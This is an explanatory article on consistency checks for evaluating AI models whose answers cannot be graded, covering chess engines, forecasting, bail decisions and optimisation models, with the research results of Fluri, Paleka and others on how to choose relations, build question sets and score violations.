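# Consistency checks for evaluating AI models whose answers nobody can grade

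## Why some AI answers cannot be graded, and what a consistency check is

A consistency check tests an AI model without an answer key. An evaluator asks the model two or more related questions and compares its answers with each other. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one of those numbers is wrong, and the evaluator can tell without waiting for the outcome. Software testers have worked this way since the 1990s. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed the method for superhuman models, which perform a task better than any human available to grade them. Evaluators of such a model don't have the ground truth, which is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it.

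### Three ways to lack an answer key

Chess engines illustrate the problem. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far above human level, rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win), estimating the result if both sides play as well as possible. Anyone can grade the engine as a whole by letting it play and counting its wins. But no grandmaster can say whether 0.31 was the right number for a particular position, because the grandmaster's own estimate is worse than the engine's. A stronger engine could grade the estimate where one exists, but Fluri and colleagues are interested in the case where nothing better than the tested model is available.

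Nobody can grade a forecast about 2035 today, however good or bad the forecaster is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with asking about past events instead. Evaluators often do not know what a model's training data contained, so the model may have already seen the outcome in training. Some kinds of question also lack suitable past cases. Before 2020, for example, an evaluator who cared about pandemics had little to test on.

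In a bail decision, a court chooses whether to release a suspect before trial. If the court keeps the suspect in jail, nobody ever finds out what the suspect would have done outside, so waiting does not help to grade the decision. People also disagree about which decision is right even when they agree on the facts, especially when fairness is involved.

Being better than people is not by itself the obstacle. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It came with no paper to read; written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Nobody could mark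 that by hand, and yet the proof had its grade within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four criteria:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is that statement and no other.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

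People must still judge whether the formal statement means what it should, and a statement is short enough to read. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement of this result but did not judge the proof. Szeider found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound.

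An AI model's answer cannot be graded when it is beyond human graders' ability to judge and there is no trustworthy automated way to check it. For example, a chess model's evaluation of a position as 0.31 comes with no proof that a machine could check line by line.

### The definition

Let *f* be the model, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ some inputs, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ the ground truths for those inputs. The evaluator does not know the *y*s. What the evaluator needs is a pair of relations that people can verify: an input relation *P*, such as "the second question is the negation of the first", and an output relation *Q*, such as "the two probabilities sum to one". The pair makes a usable rule if

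*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

In words: whenever *P* holds of the inputs, *Q* holds of the correct answers, whatever those turn out to be. Fluri and colleagues then call the model consistent with respect to (*P*, *Q*) if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)).

The second line is the first with the model's answers in place of the true ones. If the model is right on every input in the set, then *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁ and so on, the two lines coincide, and *Q* must hold of the model's answers whenever *P* holds. "If A then B" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B then not A". So if *P* holds and the model's answers break *Q*, at least one of those answers is wrong. Such a set of inputs is called a violation.

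The argument does not identify which answer is wrong, and more than one may be. A model must satisfy *Q* to be right about everything in the set, but satisfying *Q* is not enough, since many wrong answers satisfy it too. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event and 10% to its negation has met the condition, but may still be very wrong about the event.

One violation refutes the claim that a model is consistent, but proving the claim would require covering all possible inputs. Fluri and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for simple relations, which means that nobody has a fast general method for it.

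The outcome of a yes-or-no question is either 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0.7 matches neither, and it is unclear what would make it correct. Paleka and colleagues therefore require a consistency rule to hold both for the outcomes, however events turn out, and for the probabilities an ideal forecaster would give. An ideal forecaster is one whose model of the world accurately accounts for whatever is truly random. If a pair of forecasts breaks such a rule, at least one of them differs from the ideal forecaster's.

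### Argentina and the 2026 World Cup

Fluri and colleagues illustrate the definition with football. If a model gives a 50% probability to "Argentina will win the 2026 FIFA World Cup", it must give at least 50% to "Argentina survives the group stage", because a team cannot win the tournament without surviving this opening round, which eliminates the weakest teams.

The input relation *P* is that the first event cannot happen without the second, which anyone who knows the tournament format can confirm. The output relation *Q* is that the first probability is no larger than the second. To see why *P* forces *Q*, split survival into its two cases:

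Pr(survives) = Pr(survives and wins the cup) + Pr(survives and then loses).

The first term is the probability of winning the cup, since every winner has survived the group stage. The second term cannot be negative, so the answer must be at least 50%.

Suppose the model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Then 50% is too high, 40% is too low, or both. The check can't show which, and deciding takes knowledge of football. If the model instead answers exactly 50% to both questions, it passes. But those two numbers together imply that Argentina is certain to win the tournament once it gets through the group stage, which no sane forecaster believes. The check misses that mistake. To catch it, an evaluator would need to ask another question, such as how likely Argentina is to win if it gets through.

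Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final on 19 July, according to Michigan Public's *Spain is the 2026 World Cup champion* (2026), so Argentina survived the group stage but did not win the tournament. Those outcomes, coded as 1 and 0, satisfy *Q*, as any outcomes would have. They do not settle whether 50% was a bad forecast, because a team with a real 50% chance of winning loses half the time. But the answers 50% and 40% together would have shown that the model had made an error on the day it gave them.

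### Four small examples

The same definition covers relations that look quite different, such as these four from the chess and forecasting tests of Fluri and colleagues.

| Check | Related inputs (*P*) | What the correct answers must satisfy (*Q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Two wordings of the question whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035 | The two probabilities are equal |
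| Symmetry | A chess position without pawns or castling rights, and the same position after a quarter turn of the board | The two evaluations are equal |
| Negation | "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" and "Will half or less of it be women?" | The two probabilities sum to one |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100 m world record in 2028, and in 2032 | The later time is no slower than the earlier one |

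Symmetry is a kind of equivalence. Two paraphrases are equivalent because they have the same meaning, and two symmetric positions in a game are equivalent because the rules treat them the same way. The rules of chess treat all sides of the board alike except for pawns, which move in only one direction, and castling, which needs a king and a rook on their starting squares.

A consistency check asks a model different questions whose correct answers constrain each other, and it can expose a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. This differs from a majority vote, in which a developer asks a model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer, hoping it is better.

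### Hard and soft checks

In a hard check, the output relation must hold whenever the input relation does. The negation check is hard because the rules of probability allow no exceptions. The sprint record check is nearly hard, because the record can only improve unless officials annul an old one.

In a soft check, the relation only has to hold approximately or usually, and a violation needs further review before anyone calls it an error. One of the chess tests is soft. An engine's evaluation is supposed to assume best play from both sides, so it should not change when somebody plays the engine's best move. In practice it drifts a little, because each move leaves less of the game uncertain. Fluri and colleagues put the unavoidable drift at roughly 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of half-moves (single moves by one player) left in the game. They do not count discrepancies of that size as failures,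 but a swing from near-certain win to near-certain loss is too large to attribute to this drift.

The reason to prefer hard checks is soundness, the property that every reported violation reflects a real error. Soundness depends on *P* at least as much as on *Q*. For example, two wordings of one question must get the same answer, but a paraphrase check is sound only if the wordings do ask the same question. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write the paraphrases for their forecasting test and removed the invalid ones by hand. They concede that some of those they kept may plausibly describe different events. In such cases, the check can report a violation even when the model answered both versions correctly. The contrapositive is logically valid, so if a reported violation is false, the mistake is in the claim that *P* held or in the claim that *P* forces *Q*.

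To get soundness, an evaluator gives up detection power, the share of a model's real errors that a check can expose. Fluri and colleagues call this completeness. It can be very low. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes three checks even though its answers carry no information: its probabilities for a question and its negation sum to one, its answers to paraphrases match, and it never rates a team as more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage. It fails one of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, which requires the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A* to equal the probability of both together. The forecaster's answers make the left side 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side 0.5.

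Detection power therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on the check. It is also difficult to measure in the cases that matter, because counting a model's real errors requires the ground truth that the evaluator lacks. An evaluator can increase detection power by including soft checks, but this produces more false alarms and more work for whoever reviews them. Fluri and colleagues mostly used hard checks, and they expect this to become more difficult as models improve and their errors become rare.

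### Where the idea came from

In software testing, a test oracle is a way to determine the right output of a program. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers often have no oracle. For example, when a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But the tester can run the program again from the destination back to the start and check that the distance is the same. The tester can also pick a point along the returned route, ask for the shortest distances from the start to that point and from there to the destination, and check that they add up to the original distance. The return-trip check works only if every link runs both ways, because one-way streets can make the distance back different even when the program is correct. Chen and colleagues tell testers to assume that errors remain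 in a program even when its output looks right. They also repeat a warning from earlier work on automatic program checkers that an accepted output may still be wrong, although a rejected one is definitely wrong.

Machine-learning researchers had adopted the method well before 2023, mostly to test that irrelevant changes to an input do not change the output. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, 2022) extended this with a language for stating what must hold across any number *k* of runs. Its standard example is a monotonicity check over two runs of a bank's credit model. If the model denies someone a loan and that person's income then falls, the model should still deny the loan. The same project included a legal experiment similar to the later bail test, but on simpler models.

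Fluri and colleagues posted their paper on 16 June 2023 and revised it twice, the last time on 19 October. A shorter version, covering chess and forecasting but not the law, appeared at a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year. The full paper appeared at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which met in Toronto from 9 to 11 April 2024, according to the bibliography dblp.

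Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. They claim novelty only for the setting, in which ground truth is "not merely expensive to obtain, but explicitly beyond human knowledge". That description fits chess evaluations better than their other two domains, forecasting and law, though they found consistency violations in all three. A forecast is beyond human knowledge only until its date arrives, and the language models of 2023 were not superhuman at forecasting or law. Fluri and colleagues used those tasks as stand-ins because they had few superhuman systems outside games to test.

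Bail decisions may not fit the definition, which assumes that a ground truth exists even if nobody knows it. Where people dispute the right decision, there may be none. A consistency check can still work, because it needs only a relation that every defensible standard would respect. People who disagree about nearly every individual bail case can still agree, for example, that a longer criminal record should not turn a refusal into a release.

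## Choosing which relations to test

The rule about criminal records is useful because people are more confident in it than in any single bail decision. Most tasks have many such relations, which differ widely in how many and which errors they expose.

### Where to find relations that people are sure of

Fluri and colleagues took the relations they tested from the rules of a game, the axioms of probability, quantities that can only grow, and rankings that nobody disputes.

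The rules of chess provide relations to test besides board symmetries. When a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who ought to win, so an engine should rate that player's chances the same before and after. If White and Black swap set-ups and the turn to move switches too, the engine should give each side the chances it previously gave the other. In both cases, an amateur can confirm that the two positions are equivalent without being able to evaluate either.

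The axioms of probability apply to any subject. Bayes' rule, for instance, requires that

Pr(*A* given *B*) × Pr(*B*) = Pr(*B* given *A*) × Pr(*A*).

Both sides equal the probability that *A* and *B* both happen, so the four forecasts must be consistent with each other even if nobody knows how likely *A* or *B* is.

Nobody knows how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2040, but the total can't be smaller than the total by 2036. The word "by" matters, because the number who climb it in a single year can fall.

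Fluri and colleagues made a criminal record worse by changing a misdemeanour to a felony or adding prior crimes, and kept the suspect's demographic details the same. If one suspect has the longer record and the other faces the more serious charge, people no longer agree on who should find it harder to get bail.

Relations can also come from mathematical theory. Companies use optimisation software to find, say, the cheapest delivery plan, and language models can now translate a written problem into the mathematical model that this software solves. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test such translations without knowing the correct one. For example, if a problem allows "at most 200" of something, raising the limit cannot make the best plan worse, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. This argument proves the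 relation, so it is safe to use.

Other relations sound just as safe but are false. An earlier tester cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and reports an error if the best result then moves by less than 5%, on the assumption that the limit must be missing from the model. But a limit can be present and make no difference, as when a firm has far more warehouse space than it needs. Li and Hai rebuilt this tester and ran it on correct models. It flagged 54.9% of them, while their own relations flagged none. A product that earns nothing can't always be ignored either, because a bakery with a contract for 100 loaves may have to bake some that earn nothing.

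People write few invalid relations when a task has a clear specification. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) gave computing students three hours of training and asked them to write relations for five Java programs. The students wrote 99 valid relations and 11 invalid ones, and a trainer could usually spot an invalid one in under a minute.

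Relations are harder to test in ordinary language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested three language models with 36 relations, reviewed 937 of the violations by hand, and found that only about 60% were real errors. Some false alarms occurred because the rewriting step changed a text too much or too little for the relation to apply.

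### Which output to compare

A chess engine produces both a best move and an estimate of the result, and an evaluator could compare either across equivalent positions. Fluri and colleagues compare the estimate. They advise finding a quantity that governs the model's decisions and can take many values.

An engine chooses moves that lead to positions it rates highly, so its estimates determine its decisions. Comparing the chosen moves reveals little. Two engines with opposite estimates of a position can easily choose the same move, and when two moves are almost equally good, a tiny change in the estimates can switch the choice.

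Answers are less likely to agree by chance when they can take many values. Suppose a model's answers to two equivalent questions are unrelated. If it can only answer yes or no, and gives each answer half the time, the answers match half the time. If it gives probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they fall within 0.05 of each other about one time in ten.

A yes-or-no output also hides changes that do not alter the answer. In the bail test, the model could answer only yes, no or undecided, so it could become much more willing to release a suspect after the evaluator added a felony and still answer no both times. Fluri and colleagues also tested a classifier that gives the probability that a case contains a human rights violation. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the verdict flipped only if the original probability was close to 50%. Further from 50%, a shift of the same size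 changes the probability but not the verdict, so only a check on the probability can detect it.

When answers are free text, someone must first decide whether two of them agree. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two texts were, and treated a score above 0.8 as agreement. Before the main test, they set their cut-offs to keep 75% of the real errors in a trial sample and accepted that they would miss the rest.

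A language model's stated probability is a less reliable choice for a consistency check than an engine's estimate, though both are numbers. The engine uses its estimates to choose moves, while a language model that gives a probability of 70% may not act on that figure.

### Which wrong answers would pass

Before running a check, an evaluator can imagine a bad model and work out whether it would pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is a good example because the arithmetic is easy. The table shows how it does on all ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, where F(*A*) is the forecast for event *A*.

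| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | With 50% everywhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(*A*) + F(not *A*) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase | F(*A*) = F(*A* reworded) | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Consequence (*A* implies *B*) | F(*A*) ≤ F(*B*) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| And-or | F(*A*) + F(*B*) = F(*A* or *B*) + F(*A* and *B*) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| And | F(*A* and *B*) is at least F(*A*) + F(*B*) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(*A*) and F(*B*) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
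| Or | F(*A* or *B*) is at least the larger of F(*A*) and F(*B*) and at most F(*A*) + F(*B*) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| But | F(*A* or *B*) = F(*A*) + F(*B* but not *A*) | 0.5 against 1 | Fail |
| Conditional | F(*A*) × F(*B* given *A*) = F(*A* and *B*) | 0.25 against 0.5 | Fail |
| Chained conditional | F(*A*) × F(*B* given *A*) × F(*C* given *A* and *B*) = F(*A* and *B* and *C*) | 0.125 against 0.5 | Fail |
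| Expected evidence | F(*A*) = F(*A* given *B*) × F(*B*) + F(*A* given not *B*) × F(not *B*) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |

The forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, including some that look demanding. The and-or check relates four separate questions, and the expected-evidence check uses two conditional forecasts, but neither detects an uninformed forecaster.

A simple relation can expose a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. A league football match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win, so the three probabilities must sum to 1, but this forecaster's sum to 1.5. No forecaster that gives the same answer *c* to every question can pass both this check and the negation check. The negation check requires *c* + *c* = 1, so *c* must be 1/2, while the football check requires 3*c* = 1, so *c* must be 1/3.

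A slightly cleverer bad forecaster passes both by giving each of the three results a probability of 1/3 and the negation of each result 2/3, whichever teams are playing. These numbers obey the rules of probability, so no check in the table can detect the problem. The evaluator would need a relation based on knowledge of football, for example that a team is more likely to beat the same opponent at home than away. This is a soft check, because an injury to a key player between the two matches could make the away win more likely.

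### Relations that catch different errors

The same exercise can show which relations complement each other. Suppose a firm must buy 10 tonnes of sand. Supplier A charges $10 a tonne and supplier B charges $12. A correct optimisation model assigns the whole order to A, for a total of $100. A faulty model that doubles A's price assigns the order to B instead, for $120.

When the evaluator changes one number at a time, the faulty model's answers change as they should: the total never falls when A's price rises, the total is zero when the firm needs no sand, and the model stops buying from A when A's price becomes enormous.

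The evaluator then swaps the two prices, so that A charges $12 and B charges $10. The suppliers differ only in price, so the lowest total should not change. But the faulty model now counts A's price as $24 and buys from B, so its total drops from $120 to $100, which exposes the error.

Li and Hai prove more generally that if a model misreads a single number by a constant factor, their tests that change one number at a time miss the error when they rely only on the model's own structure. A swap catches it in typical cases, provided the two items play the same role in the problem. They also prove that none of their tests can detect certain errors. For example, a model that doubles both prices spends $200 before and after the swap. Li and Hai call this error harmless because the firm still buys from the right supplier, but it would matter to anyone who used the total as a budget.

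They then planted errors in correct models, and the full set of tests caught 56.1% of the main types. Some of the faulty models still produced the right final number by accident, so checking it against an answer key could not have exposed them. The tests caught 40.4% of these models.

Liu and colleagues measured how many relations a tester needs. They made 4,733 copies of their five programs and planted one fault in each copy. For the lower benchmark, they ran random inputs and counted only crashes, and for the upper one, they compared each output with that of the correct program. On average, three to six arbitrarily chosen relations, depending on the program, closed 90% of the gap between the benchmarks.

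Four experienced testers sorted the relations into groups by similarity, and Liu and colleagues compared sets drawn from different groups with random sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program, the varied sets found significantly more faults and did so more reliably. Liu and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the relations matters more than their number, and that a small team with different backgrounds may do better than a large team with similar ones.

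The figure of three to six probably does not carry over to strong AI models. Liu and colleagues explain the figure by analogy with polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *n* agree at no more than *n* points, so a few test points will almost always distinguish them. Similarly, a fault in a short program tends to spoil many of its outputs. By contrast, a strong chess engine gets most positions roughly right and is badly wrong only occasionally.

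The language-model experiments of Cho and colleagues support the same conclusion. The researchers used questions with known answers, so they could count the errors their relations missed. In about 27% of their tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held. In about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. So on average, a relation failed for only about one in four wrong answers. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed even though the original answer was right, which suggests that the model answered the altered question incorrectly. The answer key did not cover those errors.

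Violation rates for single relations varied widely around these averages, from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from a task in which the model names the relationship between two people or things in a text. If Anna is Ben's employer, swapping the names should change the answer from "employer" to "employee". Cho and colleagues list this relation among those testers could try first, because it produced many violations and few false alarms.

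A large set of relations can have little variety. Cho and colleagues collected 191 from earlier research, and by far the most common kind is an equivalence check. One replaces words with synonyms, another replaces only nouns, and a third replaces words in only one part of the input. A model's results on one check may also be a poor predictor of its results on another. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 in a way that improved its negation results, its paraphrase results got slightly worse.

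Researchers have begun to automate finding and choosing relations. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) uses search algorithms to select relations for testing language models. *MR-Coupler* (2026) generates tests for software by analysing how a program's functions are coupled. Language models can also propose relations. A survey of this work, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), warns that some of their proposals sound plausible but are logically invalid, so checking that relations hold becomes slower than finding them. The survey recommends testing each proposal against specifications, existing tests and known constraints before adopting it.

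Li and Hai's tests need to know the role of each number in a problem, such as a cost or a capacity. When humans annotated the roles, the tests flagged no correct optimisation models. In another experiment, a language model assigned the roles, and Li and Hai examined 155 flags on optimisation models whose final number was right. They traced only 23.2% of these flags to structural defects in the optimisation models, and most of the rest to wrongly assigned roles. The share caused by structural defects might be higher among all flags, since an optimisation model with the right final number is more likely to be correct. Li and Hai removed most of these false alarms by skipping a test whenever the optimisation model used a number in a way that contradicted its assigned role.

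### Trying a check where the answers are known

Once the outcomes are known, an evaluator can test whether the forecasters that did badly on a check were also less accurate. Paleka and colleagues did this with one set of 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and another set of 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

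Two scores measure inconsistency. The arbitrage score is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. The frequentist score measures how far the forecasts stray from what random sampling error would explain. Lower is better for both, as it is for the Brier score, so a positive correlation with the Brier score means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would be none.

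| Check | Arbitrage, forecasting sites | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
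| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Measured by the arbitrage score, the conditional check tracked accuracy closely on questions from the forecasting sites (0.92), while the "or" check hardly tracked it (0.14). Negation looked useful on those questions (0.60), but on the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent under negation were, if anything, less accurate (−0.36).

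The three checks that expose the always-50% forecaster, "but" and the two conditional checks, also have the three highest arbitrage correlations on the news questions. This may be because a forecaster can do well on negation, but not on the conditional checks, by staying close to 50%. Paleka and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the low arbitrage correlation for "but" on the forecasting-site questions (0.20) does not fit it.

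All of these correlations rest on few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues built theirs from eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any that scored worse than 0.25. Even with sixteen independent forecasters, a check unrelated to accuracy would, 95% of the time, produce a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. The negative result for negation may therefore be noise. The conditional check's correlation is outside that range on both sets of questions, which is better evidence. But it is also the best of ten on the forecasting-site questions, and the best of several results tends to overstate the true correlation.

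Better models also tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, so the two can rise together even if consistency gives no further information about accuracy. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the same Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and got 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The arbitrage score for all ten checks together did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional check did much better than the exam. An evaluator choosing from this list should start with the conditional check, though the correlation may disappear if developers train their models to pass it.

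Questions with known answers can also show how much an evaluator gains from repeating and varying a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, uses 544 questions that are easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every repeat.

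This demand is stricter than a consistency check, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent but still fails. But the five best models got at least one answer right in every family, so each family they failed contained both right and wrong answers. An evaluator without the answer key could have found at least some of these failures by looking for disagreement.

The failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The sources of the errors are more useful for choosing relations. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. An evaluator testing a model that reads images should therefore vary the picture as well as paraphrase the question.

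## Building the test questions and scoring violations

A relation such as negation can test a model only once somebody has written questions that stand in that relation. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Collect base questions.
2. Write related questions to go with them, such as negations or paraphrases.
3. Verify that the input relation *P* holds within each set.
4. Ask the model each question separately.
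5. Compute a violation score from the answers to each set.
6. Choose a threshold above which a score counts as a violation.

Each step involves choices, so two evaluators can test the same model on the same relation and report very different violation rates.

### Writing related questions

Fluri and colleagues built a forecasting test of 1,220 questions. They took 175 questions and their negations from Autocast, an existing collection of forecasting questions, along with 104 others that they paraphrased in three ways each. They wrote the rest partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. These were 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, each asked for five different years, and 51 sets of four questions for Bayes' rule.

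Paleka and colleagues automated most of the work with GPT-4o, which turned their base questions into sets for each of the ten checks. It also wrote new base questions about events up to 2028, and they kept 900 of these. Questions based on news articles mostly had the answer "yes", because newspapers usually report things that happened. To correct this, they had the model change names and places, so that a question about Tesla updating its cars in China became one about Ford in the United States.

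A good forecasting question has a title and a list of resolution criteria, the conditions that settle the answer. A related question has to match both. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", whose criteria require that the crew be alive on landing and go outside at least once. If the crew lands but never leaves the spacecraft, the answer is no. The answer is also no for a careless negation that leaves out these criteria, such as "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 2030?" The two questions are therefore not opposites, and their correct probabilities sum to less than one.

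The example's title also conflicts with its criteria, because the title says "before 2030" while the criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. A forecaster could reasonably follow the title in one question and the criteria in its negation, and the evaluator would then record a violation.

### How the input relation fails, and how to catch it

Small changes in wording can invalidate a paraphrase check. Fluri and colleagues give an example set of four questions about armed conflict between the United States and China before 2050. The original asks about at least 100 deaths, but one paraphrase asks about at least 100 "casualties", which often includes the wounded. A forecaster would therefore be right to give that version a higher probability. The set had passed a manual review. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a short account of such tests on language models, adds that even a deliberate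 misspelling can accidentally change a text's meaning.

Combined questions are harder still to write, because "Will *A* happen or will *B* happen?" sounds like a request to pick one of the two. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o to write "Will either of the following occur", followed by a lettered list, and to keep every detail of both sets of criteria. They say only the newest language models of the time could do this.

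Some combinations of questions are logically valid but odd. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. The rules of probability still apply, so a violation would be an error, but it would be little evidence of how a model handles questions that people actually ask. To avoid such combinations, they had GPT-4o rate 2,000 candidates from 0 to 10 for how much sense it made to consider the questions together, and kept the 200 highest-rated ones for each check.

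GPT-4o then reviewed the finished sets and rejected those that did not fit their intended relation. One example in its instructions pairs the question of whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050 with the question of whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. GPT-4o should reject this pair because the first implies the second only if the world's population is large enough. It should also reject a pair in which the second question only makes the definition of an epidemic vaguer. It can accept a pair in which the second question lowers the threshold for an epidemic from 15 infections per 100,000 people to 10, because any outbreak that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

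The same model wrote and checked the sets, so its review could repeat a misreading it made when writing them. The authors served as the human reviewers, commenting on generated questions through a feedback form. They used the comments to improve the instructions, which is a lighter check than approving every set.

Verification has to become stricter as models improve. Suppose 2% of 1,000 sets are invalid and all 20 of these produce violations. If the model also breaks the relation in 30% of the valid sets, there are about 300 real errors, and the 20 false alarms matter little. If it breaks the relation in only 1% of the valid sets, there are about 10 real errors, and two thirds of the reported violations are false. An evaluator with little time should therefore first review the sets that produced violations.

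Another solution is to choose questions whose logic needs no review. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ask about stock returns. They divide the possible returns on a given day into four ranges. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one, these ranges combine into 14 events, such as "the return is in one of the two middle ranges". Simple arithmetic shows which events contain, exclude or complement each other. But all the questions are about one narrow subject.

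### Tests written by the model under test

GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases and some of the other questions in the 2023 forecasting test, and it was also one of the two models tested. Fluri and colleagues think this makes GPT-4's results look too good, because a model may do better on questions that resemble its own output.

Later research on ordinary benchmarks has found that tests written by a model tend to favour that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models write translation tests and grade the results, and each model ranked itself first. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally scored better on benchmarks they had written, by an average of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another.

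The bias may be smaller in a consistency check. Xu and colleagues traced it to both the writing and the grading, and a consistency check on probabilities needs only arithmetic for grading. A model can also make itself look worse by writing bad paraphrases, which produce false alarms. If the question sets are valid, a violation is an error no matter who wrote them, but a low violation rate on self-written questions is probably too optimistic. Having a different model, or several models, write the test is an easy precaution.

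### Asking the questions

If a model gets a question and its negation in the same conversation, it can calculate the second probability by subtracting the first from one. Evaluators therefore ask each question in a fresh session. Andrews and Sarkar add that this resembles real use, in which different people ask related questions without seeing each other's answers.

The instructions around a question also affect consistency. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its rate of strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold. Cho and colleagues keep the instructions identical within each set and change only the text that the relation is about. Otherwise the evaluator cannot tell whether the question or the instructions made the answers differ.

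### Separating inconsistency from random variation

A language model can also give different answers to exactly the same question, because it samples its words partly at random. A parameter called temperature controls how random the sampling is, but answers from OpenAI's models varied somewhat even at temperature zero.

To measure how much random variation contributed to paraphrase violations, Fluri and colleagues repeated their paraphrase test on GPT-3.5-turbo, but asked each question four times in the same wording instead of in four different wordings. They counted a strong violation whenever the highest and lowest of the four forecasts differed by more than 0.2. This happened in about 6% of the repeated-question sets, compared with about 30% of the paraphrase sets. Random variation therefore explains about a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations, and most of the rest must come from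 the change of wording. The control covers one model and one check, so it does not measure the noise in the negation or Bayes results.

Each of those forecasts was the median of several answers. Fluri and colleagues asked every question three times at temperature zero, or six times at temperature 0.5. Taking the median reduces the effect of a single outlier. If a model answers 0.60, 0.62 and 0.10, the median is 0.60, whereas the mean is 0.44.

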